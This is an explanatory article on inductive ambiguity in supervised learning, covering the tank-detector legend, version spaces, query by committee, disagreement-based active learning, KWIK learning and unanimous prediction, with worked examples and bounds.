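# Detecting when training data fit several different rules, and asking which was meant

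## When labelled examples fit more than one rule

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives examples with the right answers, called labels, and looks for a rule that reproduces those answers. The examples rarely determine a single rule, because two or more plausible rules can agree on every labelled example and still disagree on new inputs. This is called inductive ambiguity. A program that adopts one of these rules has guessed what its users meant, usually without any outward sign of having guessed. Most methods for detecting inductive ambiguity keep or train several rules, find inputs on which they disagree, and ask a person for the right answers to those inputs.

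### The tank story

The standard example is a story about tanks, which *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) sets in the early days of neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units, with connection strengths that training adjusts). The army wanted a network that could spot tanks half hidden in a wood. Researchers photographed the wood with and without tanks and trained the network on some of the pictures. It sorted the remaining pictures correctly but failed completely on new ones taken in the same wood. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows.

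Other versions of the story change almost every detail but keep the moral. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, cites Dreyfus and Dreyfus for the story, but in its version the network separates Soviet tanks in sunshine from American tanks under cloud. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) starts from a version with the weather reversed, with tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen gathered dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They set the story anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War, some of the tanks are plywood, and in one version the network tells the photos apart by how a laboratory developed two rolls of film.

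The tank-detector failure probably didn't happen, at least not as anyone tells it. Kaufman and Branwen both looked for a first-hand account and found none. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend", but Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he reused the passage in a book the same year. The most likely source of the story is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email that Branwen reproduces, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested at the talk that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

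Branwen connects the talk with a real project at the company Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and colleagues worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal remembered the method as working well enough that the Army classified the final reports. A 1962 report that he co-wrote describes an image-processing step that removes absolute brightness, the cue that the network in the story supposedly learned. One of Kaufman's reasons for doubt, that no participant ever came forward, is weaker than it seems because so much of this work was secret. O'Connor (2022) found in declassified Central Intelligence Agency files a hidden effort, from 1963 through 1966, to turn the perceptron, an early neural network, into a tool for interpreting photographs. Secrecy could have hidden a failure, but nobody has produced a record of one.

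A better-attested case comes from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. In a footnote, Taylor and colleagues describe microscope slides of bugs, made on different days, with bubbles whose size revealed the answer. Dietterich's own account, which Branwen quotes, differs in the details and is preferable. His laboratory had specimens of 54 classes of insects, in vials, in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed them in alcohol one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol differently on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well until a saliency map, an image that marks which pixels drive a network's output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

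Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger, because image networks now usually begin with training on a million or more varied pictures, and engineers routinely brighten and darken the training images at random, which makes brightness hard to use as a cue. He is right about brightness, but engineers vary it because they already know it should not matter, and nobody in Dietterich's laboratory knew to vary the bubbles. Branwen's own list of real cases includes a contest to identify fish in photographs, where a network did well at first but failed on the organisers' validation pictures because it had been using the boat in the picture to identify the species.

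### Four rules that fit

The story may never have happened, but its logic is sound, and a small model makes it precise. Suppose we record only whether each photograph shows a tank and whether the day was sunny. There are then four possible kinds of photograph, but the training set contains only two, tanks on sunny days labelled "yes" and empty fields on cloudy days labelled "no".

A *hypothesis*, or rule, is a function from inputs to labels that a learner could adopt. With four kinds of input and two possible labels there are 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses. The training labels fix the answer on two kinds of input and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 hypotheses fit. The set of hypotheses that fit all the labelled data seen so far is the *version space*, and here it has exactly these members:

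| Rule | Sunny tank (labelled yes) | Cloudy empty field (labelled no) | Cloudy tank (unseen) | Sunny empty field (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tank" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "sunny" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "tank or sunny" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "tank and sunny" | yes | no | no | no |

In the story, the army meant "tank" and the network learned "sunny". The compound rules "tank and sunny" and "tank or sunny" are easy to forget, but they change how much a learner has to ask. If a person labels a cloudy tank "yes", that eliminates "sunny" and "tank and sunny" but leaves "tank" and "tank or sunny". The the second of these would raise the alarm over every empty field in good weather, and only a "no" label for a sunny empty field rules it out. Asking about the cloudy tank and asking about the sunny empty field are both *disambiguating queries*, meaning that any answer rules out at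 least one remaining hypothesis. Asking about another sunny tank would rule out nothing.

Sunshine in this example is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but is not what the label means. It predicts every training label correctly, so this is also a case of *complete correlation*. If the training pictures included one tank on a cloudy day, the correlation would no longer be complete. The rule "sunny" would get that picture wrong, and the labels would contain some evidence against the rule, whether or not a given learner used that evidence. Machine-learning papers often use the term *underspecification* for data or a training procedure that does not single out one rule.

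The labelled training examples are the *source data*. The *target data* are the inputs, usually unlabelled, on which people will actually use the model. For an army, these include tanks under cloud. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common in the target data, "sunny" gives the intended answer on half of them. This matches the version in *Detecting Tanks*, where the Pentagon's own tests found that the network did no better than chance. The compound rules would be right three times in four, so their failure would be harder to notice.

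### Why more of the same data cannot help

A natural response is to collect more photographs. Suppose the army collects a million, all of them sunny tanks or cloudy empty fields, and suppose that each label has the same small chance ε of being wrong. The label "yes" on a sunny tank has probability 1 − ε if the true rule is "tank", and the same probability under each of the other three rules, since all four predict "yes" there. After n photographs with k wrong labels, every rule in the table assigns the labels the probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏεᵏ. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies each rule's prior plausibility by that number. The number is common to all four, so it cancels:

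P("tank" | data) / P("sunny" | data) = P("tank") / P("sunny").

The photographs are strong evidence against the twelve hypotheses outside the version space, but they don't change the relative odds of the four inside it.

A held-out test set from the same source is no better at distinguishing the rules. The researchers in *Detecting Tanks* trained a network on 100 of their 200 photographs, and it then classified the other 100 without an error. This test could show that the network hadn't just memorised a hundred special cases. It couldn't show whether the network had learned to recognise tanks or weather, because the held-out pictures also had tanks under cloud and empty forest in sunshine. The weather is reversed in the four-rule example, but all four rules in the table would still score 100 out of 100 on held-out photographs of sunny tanks and cloudy empty fields.

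Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that a network has so many adjustable parameters that even tens of thousands of correct training cases do not determine them uniquely. Two networks with different starting configurations can therefore agree on the training cases and differ completely on new inputs. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also complained that the successes reported at the time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on additional test cases. Choosing a network this way can separate one that learned "tank" from one that learned "sunny" only if the additional cases include a tank on a cloudy day or an empty field on a sunny day.

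It helps to label examples that combine features in ways the source data lack, or to collect the data in a way that produces such combinations. Dietterich drew the second lesson, concluding that one should always randomise, even without knowing what needs controlling. If the students had photographed insects from all 54 classes in shuffled order, the bubbles would not have predicted the species.

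A learner that detects that several rules fit its data also has to identify which kind of uncertainty it faces. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about which rule is right, and more labels could remove it if they fall where the rules disagree. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the label itself, which remains even when the rule is known. A learner that gives the four rules equal weight will put the probability of "yes" for a cloudy tank at 50%, since two of the four rules give "yes". It should also assign 50% to a photograph so blurred that the labellers toss a coin over it. One label on a cloudy tank settles the answer for all cloudy tanks, while a thousand labels on blurred photographs leave the next one at 50%. A single probability does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, so a learner that asks whenever its confidence is low will waste questions on blurred photographs.

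### Naming the problem

Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network would need the human brain's size, architecture and socialisation, among other things, to share people's sense of a reasonable generalisation. Two decades later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a less demanding goal. A learner would not need to generalise as a person would if it could notice when the examples fit more than one rule and ask which was meant.

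In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that nobody could write out human intentions in full for a machine, so it would have to learn them from data, for instance from outcomes labelled "good" or "bad". They imagined a training set in which many scenes of happy humans are labelled "good" and many scenes of needless suffering are labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits might be that people value human-shaped things that display happy emotions, and a system acting on that rule could build cheap animatronic figures with smiles. This is the tank problem again, since every happy human in the training set is also a human-shaped object that looks happy. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would identify the dimensions on which its training set gives no information, then generate queries that resemble the earlier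 training data but differ along the ambiguous dimension. In the four-rule example, such a query would show the operator a tank under cloud.

One edition of their agenda lists the problem as "Ambiguity Identification". Taylor and colleagues, who credit them with the longer name *inductive ambiguity identification*, put it first among eight research areas in 2016. They asked how to train systems to detect inputs whose classification the training data leave badly under-determined, and to report those inputs to users. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk that August, illustrates this with a cat classifier that can output "ambiguous" as well as "true" or "false". The task differs from refusing inputs that look unusual, because a photograph of a tank on a cloudy day can be ambiguous and still look ordinary.

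Taylor and colleagues added the condition that the system should query the user "only when necessary", which turns out to be most of the difficulty. If we also record a third fact about each photograph, whether there was a breeze, there are eight kinds of photograph. If the day with the tanks happened to be windy and the other day still, the training set covers two of the eight, and 2⁶ = 64 rules fit it. On each of the six unseen kinds, 32 of those rules give "yes" and 32 give "no", so a learner that treated all 64 as possible would have to ask about all six. With twenty such facts and no restriction on the rules, there would be more than a million unseen kinds of photograph, and the rules that fit would split evenly on each one.

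The definition of inductive ambiguity depends on which rules are plausible. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that an intelligent system could make some of these judgments itself, since it takes no deep knowledge of psychology to see that people care more about whether the human-shaped things are human than about whether there is a breeze. Taylor and colleagues looked to active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples a person should label (query by committee is one method). In their sketch, an active learner starts with a set of hypotheses, keeps those under which the training labels were sufficiently likely, and requests labels that will eliminate some of those that remain. But the training labels are equally likely under all 64 rules in the breeze example, so this filter removes none of them. The distinction between plausible and implausible rules must therefore already be in the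 starting set or in the weights that the learner gives its members.

Taylor and colleagues also doubted that existing guarantees for active learning would carry over to the systems they had in mind, which would make no significant mistakes after some initial period. Those guarantees usually assume either a very simple class of hypotheses or test inputs drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can sample during training. They extend the earlier tank example to show what could go wrong. The Soviets learn that the Americans have deployed a classifier and begin disguising their tanks, imperfectly, as American ones, so the target data change because the system is in use.

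## Asking where a committee of rules disagrees

The best-known algorithm for choosing disambiguating queries looks for inputs that split a sample of the surviving rules. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky considered a learner that has some labelled examples and must request as few further labels as possible. Ideally it would ask about an input that cuts the version space in half, because the answer then carries one full bit of information, the most that a "yes" or "no" can carry. But the version space of even a modest network has a complicated, high-dimensional shape, so nobody can measure the two halves. The learner therefore draws an even number of rules, the *committee*, at random from the version space. It finds an input to which half the members answer "yes" and half "no", and asks a person for the label. Then it discards every rule that the label contradicts,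 draws a new committee from the rest and repeats. The larger the committee, the closer each query comes to an exact halving.

In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997), Freund, Seung and colleagues analysed the simplest version, in which the committee has two members and unlabelled inputs arrive in a random stream. For each input, the learner draws two rules at random and asks a question only if they disagree. Suppose we run this on the four rules that fit the tank photographs, with all four kinds of photograph equally common in the stream. Sunny tanks and cloudy empty fields never prompt a question. A cloudy tank prompts one half the time, because the four rules split two against two and a random pair has an even chance of disagreeing. The same is true of a sunny empty field, so the first question takes four photographs on average. If that question is about a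 cloudy tank and the answer is "yes", the rules "tank" and "tank or sunny" remain. The second question, about a sunny empty field, then takes another eight photographs on average, and its answer leaves a single rule.

The learner needed only two labels, but it looked through about a dozen photographs to choose which two to ask about. Seung and colleagues noted that this search takes longer as the learner's error shrinks, with the time needed to find a query growing in inverse proportion to the remaining error.

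### Why halving takes so few labels

The saving is easiest to see with a threshold on a line. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the intended rule is "yes from w upwards" for some unknown w. After a few labels, w must lie between the largest number labelled "no" and the smallest labelled "yes", an interval called the version space. Labelling its midpoint halves it, whatever the answer, so after n such labels it is 2⁻ⁿ wide. A rule picked at random from the interval is wrong, on average, on a third of that width, so reducing the error to ε takes about log₂(1/(3ε)) labels. Random examples require many more labels because they increasingly fall outside the interval, where earlier labels already determine the answer. In *Two faces of active learning* (2011), Dasgupta gives an example where about 20 chosen labels do the job of a million random ones.

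Seung and colleagues found the same exponential fall in error for perceptrons, which weigh their inputs, add them up and answer by the sign of the total. Their calculation used a method from statistical physics that is not a rigorous proof. Freund and colleagues supplied a proof, under conditions that matter a good deal here. Labels contain no errors. The intended rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers (*realizability*), and in fact comes from a probability distribution over them, the prior, that the learner knows. The hypotheses have a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Finally, each query yields at least g bits on average, whatever the earlier answers were. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches error ε with fewer than

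n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) · ln(4m₀/δ)

labels, where m₀ bounds the number of unlabelled inputs it inspects. Since m₀ grows roughly as 1/ε, the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε).

The theorem's constants are loose. For the threshold, d is 1 and a two-member committee gains about 0.84 bits per query. With g set at 0.8 and both ε and δ at 1%, the formula gives an upper bound of about 560 labels, while exact halving needs six. The theorem does establish how slowly the number of labels needed grows as the error shrinks. Cutting the error by another factor of a hundred raises the bound only to about 690.

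The proof for perceptrons needs stricter conditions than the headline result suggests. It first requires enough labels on randomly chosen examples to confine the candidates to a narrow cone of directions. Its bound on g then contains the factor α⁵ᵈ, where α is the cosine of the cone's half-angle and d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions, that factor stays above one half only if every candidate lies within about three degrees of a common direction. Freund and colleagues do allow for errors in the prior. If the true probabilities exceed the assumed ones by at most a factor λ, the learner inspects about λ² times as many examples but needs few extra labels.

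### The region of disagreement

A simpler learner dispenses with the committee's random draws. Dasgupta describes an algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, known as CAL, that asks for a label whenever any two rules in the version space differ on the input. For a version space V, the inputs that qualify make up the *region of disagreement*:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}.

For the four tank rules, the region of disagreement consists of the cloudy tanks and the sunny empty fields. CAL does not look for especially informative inputs, and its success depends on how fast this region shrinks as the remaining rules get closer to the intended one.

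Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the *disagreement coefficient*. Define the distance between two rules as the share of inputs on which they differ, and let B(h*, r) be the set of rules within distance r of the intended rule h*. The coefficient is

θ = sup over r > 0 of P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r,

the largest ratio between the share of inputs that nearby rules dispute and the distance of those rules from h*. For the threshold, the rules within r of w dispute a stretch at most 2r long, so θ is 2. CAL then needs roughly θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, against something like d/ε for a learner that takes random examples.

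The coefficient also explains why the breeze in the earlier example was so troublesome. Some rules differ from the intended one on exactly one unseen kind of photograph. Each is very close to the intended rule, but together they differ from it on every unseen kind. If all kinds are equally common and the learner rules nothing out in advance, θ is the number of unseen kinds. That is two in the original example, six once we record the breeze, and over a million with twenty recorded facts. The logarithm is still in the formula, but it multiplies a number so large that it no longer helps.

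In the worst case, active learning does not help at all with some ordinary learning problems. Hanneke, Balcan and Vaughan found that these negative results disappear if the learner only has to find a good rule and need not verify that it is good, as Hanneke (2011) reports in *Activized Learning*. This helps little with detecting ambiguity, because there the learner has to know whether any rival rules remain.

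### Wrong labels

Query by committee discards a rule the first time it disagrees with a label, so one labelling mistake by the person can eliminate the intended rule. If the first cloudy tank is labelled "no" by mistake, "tank" and "tank or sunny" are both eliminated, and later questions can only distinguish between "sunny" and "tank and sunny". The damage is more obvious when a mistake contradicts an earlier label. If one sunny tank is labelled "yes" and another "no", none of the sixteen possible rules fits, so the version space is empty and no committee can be drawn from it.

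Freund and colleagues left noise as an open problem and suggested larger committees with finer measures of disagreement. DHM, a 2007 algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, instead changes the definition of the version space. It keeps a rule as long as the rule's error rate on the examples so far is within a set margin of the lowest. Where all the remaining rules agree, the learner uses their shared answer as the label. That answer may be wrong, but it shifts the measured error of every remaining rule by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. With a wide enough margin, "tank" would stay in the version space despite the mislabelled cloudy tank. The learner would keep asking about cloudy tanks, and correct labels would eventually outweigh the wrong one.

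This tolerance requires many more labels. If ν is the error rate of the best available rule, DHM needs roughly θ(d·log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²) labels to come within ε of that rate, by Dasgupta's bound. If the best rule errs on 5% of labels and the learner wants to come within 0.1% of it, ν²/ε² is 2,500. For random examples, the corresponding term, ν/ε², is 50,000. The exponential saving has shrunk to a factor of twenty, before accounting for θ, which reduces it further. A matching lower bound means that no algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² term. Wang (2011) points out that no active learner can therefore always save labels when even the best rule makes errors.

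### Refining one idea or noticing another

All these results count the labels needed to find the intended rule among the candidates. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, doubts that this is the same problem as the one in the tank story. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a learner would probably arrive at it first. It might then ask the user to label random fields of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't understand what the learner is doing, labels them all "not tanks", and the learner concludes that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks. It has found the precise boundary of the wrong concept without ever asking about a tank under cloud.

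Queries like the pixel fields have occurred in practice. Freund and colleagues recall that Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters with an algorithm that constructs its own queries, and that many of the images it produced contained no recognisable character. Drawing queries from real inputs, as the committee does, may avoid this, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the cloudy photographs all lie below 0.4 and the sunny ones above 0.6, and the learner considers only brightness thresholds. Every surviving rule labels a cloudy tank at 0.3 "no", so no committee will ask about it. The committee asks about photographs near 0.5. If these are real photographs, the person might label a tank at 0.50 "yes" and an empty field at 0.55 "no", and no threshold fits both. A learner that assumes perfect labels would then have an empty version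 space, which at least shows that something is wrong with its candidates, but a learner built to tolerate noise could treat the same two labels as mistakes.

Committees do better when the neglected possibility is among the candidate rules. Dasgupta gives an example on a line, with 45% of the data in a group at each end and two groups of 5% in between. A learner that keeps only its best current threshold will probably start with labels from the two ends alone. Its threshold then falls in one of the small groups, as does every later query. It never queries the other small group, misclassifies all of it, and ends with 5% error when another threshold would have given 2.5%. A learner that keeps the whole version space retains every threshold between the two ends, and these thresholds disagree about the other small group until someone labels part of it.

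Freund and colleagues give an example still closer to the brightness objection. In terms of photographs, it has two cameras in equal use, each with its own unknown brightness threshold. The version space is a rectangle, and a question at the midpoint of either side halves its area and yields one bit. A learner that maximises information alone could ask twenty questions about the first camera and gain twenty bits, but its error would still be about 17% because the second threshold would still be completely unknown. Ten questions about each camera would reduce the error to about 0.03%. Query by committee avoids this problem because it takes its questions from the stream of inputs. Once the first threshold is nearly settled, almost all the photographs on which two random rules differ come from the second camera.

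A committee can find a disagreement only if the examples it chooses from include a case where its rules differ. Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, argue that choosing from a fixed pool is more realistic than allowing arbitrary queries, since not every string of numbers describes a molecule, for example. But a pool of photographs from the army's original two days would contain no case where the rules differ.

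The weight the learner gives each rule matters just as much. If "tank" is put back among the candidates with probability p and brightness rules share the rest, two random draws differ on a cloudy tank with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p is one half. But a learner that favours simple rules might halve a rule's probability for every extra bit in its description. If "tank" takes twenty bits more than "sunny", p is then about one in a million, and the learner will pass over roughly half a million cloudy tanks before one prompts a question. It will have stopped looking long before that. Freund and colleagues prove that a learner that stops after a long enough run of agreement has a low error, but they average over intended rules drawn from the learner's own prior, under which people almost never mean "tank". Arbital instead proposes a learner that checks with the user even when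 one concept is by far the simplest.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about the disputed pictures, so the hard part is motivating it to ask. In the terms used here, such a reasoner would give "tank" a substantial p because it knows what people tend to mean. A reply on the same page objects that a learner still working out what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't be assumed to have that knowledge.

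CAL doesn't use the weights, so one surviving rule that disagrees with the rest is enough to make it ask, however improbable that rule is. It would ask about the first cloudy tank, and it would also ask about the breeze if any surviving rule depended on it.

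## A learner that answers only when all surviving rules agree

The guarantees for query by committee and CAL cover the average error of the learner's final rule on inputs like the ones it learned from. They allow wrong answers while it is learning. A learner already in use, deciding which photographs should raise an alarm, may need a stricter guarantee. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed one, called KWIK after the title, under which a learner may decline to answer but must never answer wrongly.

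### A game that one wrong answer loses

KWIK learning is a game between a learner and its environment. Both are given the set of hypotheses H and two tolerances, ε and δ. The environment picks the intended rule h* from H and then presents inputs one at a time. It may choose the rule and the inputs to make the game as hard as possible. For each input x, the learner outputs either a number or ⊥, a symbol for "I don't know". If the number is more than ε away from h*(x), the learner loses the game. If the output is ⊥, the learner sees a label for x. The learner may lose with probability at most δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ must stay below a bound fixed in advance.

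The guarantee doesn't require the inputs to come from a fixed distribution, so it still holds when the learner's own behaviour changes what it sees. Li and colleagues wanted this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting. In their opening example, a program repeatedly crosses a network by one of three paths and looks for the cheapest. Three known numbers describe each link, and the link's cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], but the program doesn't know this. It tries the middle path first and finds that a link described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3, a link described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1, and the whole path costs 13. The weights [1, 1, 1] also fit these observations. With these weights, the other two paths would cost 14 each, so a program that adopts them will always take the middle path and never discover that the top one costs 12.

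A KWIK learner works out which link costs its observations determine. If it has seen that a link described by [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one described by [1, 0, 0] costs 1, then a link described by [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the individual weights are, because [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0]. No combination of the two observed links gives [0, 0, 1], which appears on the top path, so the learner treats that cost as unknown and tries the path. With d unknown weights, it can meet at most d links whose costs can't be worked out from earlier ones.

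For a finite set of rules and error-free labels, Li and colleagues give an *enumeration algorithm* that works for any H:

1. Start with the version space V equal to H.
2. For each input x, collect the answers that the rules in V give.
3. If there is only one answer, output it.
4. If there are several, output ⊥, look at the label, and remove every rule that disagrees with it.

The learner eliminates at least one rule after each ⊥, so it outputs ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to stop him. With 20 patrons, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the learner outputs ⊥ at most 379 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for every group of patrons could output ⊥ about a million times.

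For the four rules that fit the tank photographs, the bound is three. If the army means "tank", the learner outputs ⊥ only twice, at the first cloudy tank and the first sunny empty field, and answers every other photograph itself. Query by committee needs the same two labels, but it could skip a cloudy tank whenever its two random rules agreed, which would only delay learning. A KWIK learner has to respond to every photograph, so it must output ⊥ at the first one on which any two surviving rules differ.

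### The price of never being wrong

Some infinite sets of rules also have good bounds on the number of labels needed. If the right answer is the distance from x to an unknown point in d dimensions, d + 1 labels are enough. Linear rules need d labels without noise and on the order of d³/ε⁴ with noise. Li and colleagues also combine learners for different kinds of rule. The combined learner runs them side by side and outputs ⊥ if any of them does or if their answers differ. In their example, the first two labelled inputs are 2 and 8, with answers 2 and 4. The only distance rule that fits both is the distance from 4, and the only straight line is x/3 + 4/3. These rules give 3 and 5/3 for the input 1, so the learner outputs ⊥ again, and the label 3 eliminates the line.

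KWIK learning is much harder for more complicated sets of rules. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear rules, which are far simpler than neural networks. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* reports the same limit.

Even simple rules can take many questions to learn. Suppose the army wants an alarm for exactly one of the 2ⁿ kinds of photograph that n yes-or-no facts can distinguish. There are 2ⁿ candidate rules, and for each new kind of photograph one of them gives "yes" and the rest give "no", so the learner must output ⊥. A "no" label then removes only one rule. With twenty facts, the learner may ask 1,048,575 questions before only one rule is left, while a learner that says "no" until someone corrects it makes one mistake. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015)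 calls the KWIK requirement "excessively strong" because of this worst case of 2ⁿ − 1 examples. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes a relaxation by Sayedi and colleagues that permits a fixed number of wrong answers. If one wrong answer were permitted in the alarm example, the learner would not need to ask any questions.

Noise increases the number of labels a KWIK learner needs, but KWIK handles one aspect of noise well. When labels are random, the learner has to report the probability of "yes" rather than the label itself. For the blurred photographs that labellers classify by tossing a coin, it outputs ⊥ until it has seen (1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) labels, or about 1,060 for an accuracy of 0.05 with 99% confidence. It then outputs "50%", which is correct, and requests no more labels, so aleatoric uncertainty leads to only a limited number of requests.

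When labels are noisy, one label can no longer eliminate a rule, so Li and colleagues add up each rule's squared errors on the inputs where the rules disagree. By their inequality, if one rule gives "yes" a probability of 0 and the other gives it a probability of 1, 32 labels bring the chance of preferring the wrong rule below 2%. If the two probabilities differ by only 0.1, the same guarantee takes 3,200 labels.

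### Checking unanimity with two rules

A learner can follow the same policy after training, when nobody is available to supply labels. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call this the unanimity principle. The learner predicts only when all rules consistent with the training data give the same output, and otherwise returns "don't know". They applied it to translating questions about United States geography into database queries. In their model, each word contributes a fixed, possibly empty, collection of database terms to the query, but the training examples don't show which word contributes which term.

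Suppose the examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", each with its query. The learner can find the terms for "area of Ohio" by starting with those for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa". This is the same arithmetic as in the network of paths. Several mappings fit the examples, because nothing shows whether "area" or "of" contributes the term for area, but they all give the same terms for "area of Ohio". The ambiguity matters only if someone uses one of the two words without the other, so the learner can leave it unresolved until then.

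Khani and colleagues need to compare only two consistent mappings, even though there may be infinitely many. They let the entries of a mapping be real numbers, so the consistent mappings form a convex region in a high-dimensional space. They take one point in the interior of the region and draw the other at random from a small ball around it. If any two mappings in the region disagree about an input, the mappings that agree with the first point about that input form a lower-dimensional slice of the region, and the random point has probability zero of landing in it. Two random draws from the four tank rules, however, miss a disagreement half the time, because those rules are separate points with no other rules between them.

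On GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 questions, Khani and colleagues trained their system on 600 and tested it on 280. It made no errors, recovered 70% of the database terms, and produced a complete query for 59% of the questions, or about 165. The best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall, which would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Khani and colleagues warn that the figures are not quite comparable, partly because the other systems use more hand-designed features. They suggest using unanimity to certify some of an ordinary system's answers, or passing the undecided questions to people. In a separate test, requesting labels only for inputs that were not combinations of those already labelled halved the number of labels needed for the same recall.

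### When the intended rule is missing

A unanimous answer is right if H contains the intended rule, an assumption called realizability. The intended rule fits all the labels, so it is among the survivors, and any answer they all give is also the intended rule's answer. Without realizability, this proof does not show that a unanimous answer is right.

In GeoQuery, for example, "largest" means "longest" in "largest river" and "biggest" in "largest city". Suppose each word must contribute fixed terms, and the training data contain "largest river", "river" and "city". Every consistent mapping then assigns "longest" to "largest" and interprets "largest city" as the longest city, so the learner returns this wrong answer instead of abstaining. Khani and colleagues avoided the problem by using pairs of adjacent words as units, which allowed the learner to represent the right mapping. They could do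 this because they already knew which words were ambiguous.

They acknowledge that their modelling assumptions are false for GeoQuery, so the perfect precision there is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't guarantee. All of the roughly 165 answers were correct, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence. They also removed training examples that no mapping could fit exactly, treating them as noise. Such examples may be mistakes, but they are also the best evidence that the intended rule is missing from those the learner considers.

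The tank photographs show why such an error can last indefinitely. Suppose the army wants an alarm only for hostile tanks, but the learner's sixteen rules refer only to tanks and sunshine. All the tanks in training are hostile, and so is the tank in the cloudy photograph that the learner asks about. After two questions, the only surviving rule is "tank". The learner will then wrongly answer "yes" for every friendly tank, without asking first, because it has no second rule that could give a different answer.

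Adding more rules that use the same features wouldn't help. Let φ(x) stand for the features of x that the hypotheses use, here tank and sunshine. A hostile tank x and a friendly tank x′ in the same weather have φ(x) = φ(x′), so every rule gives them the same answer. Once a label fixes the answer for x, every surviving rule gives that answer for x′, however many rules survive. They agree because they all lack the feature that separates the two tanks, so their answers aren't independent evidence. If r is the probability that the intended rule is in H, and q is the probability that a unanimous answer is right when the intended rule is not in H, then a unanimous answer is right with probability r + (1 − r)q. For friendly tanks q is 0, so this probability is r, which the learner's calculations set to 1.

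The learning protocol makes this problem worse. Li and colleagues require the bound on ⊥ outputs to hold even when h* is not in H, although they concede that the answers need not be accurate in that case. The learner must therefore stop asking after a limited number of ⊥ outputs, whether or not it has learned the right rule. It also sees labels only after outputting ⊥, so it is not corrected when all surviving rules agree on a wrong answer.

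A learner can sometimes still discover that H doesn't contain the intended rule. In the example with two kinds of numerical rule, suppose the intended rule is really √(2x), which also gives 2 for the input 2 and 4 for the input 8. The surviving candidates give 3 and 5/3 for the input 1, so the learner requests the label, and the answer, 1.41, eliminates both. Having no rules left proves that H was inadequate, but the learner found this out only because its two wrong rules happened to disagree on that input.

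Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that would detect patterns none of its hypotheses can model and flag its predictions accordingly. A person could provide the necessary evidence by checking some of the unanimous answers at random, but this is slow when the missing feature rarely matters. If 1% of the photographs show friendly tanks and a person checks 1% of the answers, it takes 10,000 photographs on average to catch the first error. By then the learner has misclassified about a hundred friendly tanks. The check would show that the rule "tank" is wrong, but the learner still couldn't represent "hostile".

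### Weakening the assumption

Li and colleagues left the case where h* lies outside H as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied this case by allowing the best available rule to have some approximation error. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still makes reinforcement learning efficient, but that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, even for linear rules, which need only d labels when one of them is exactly right.

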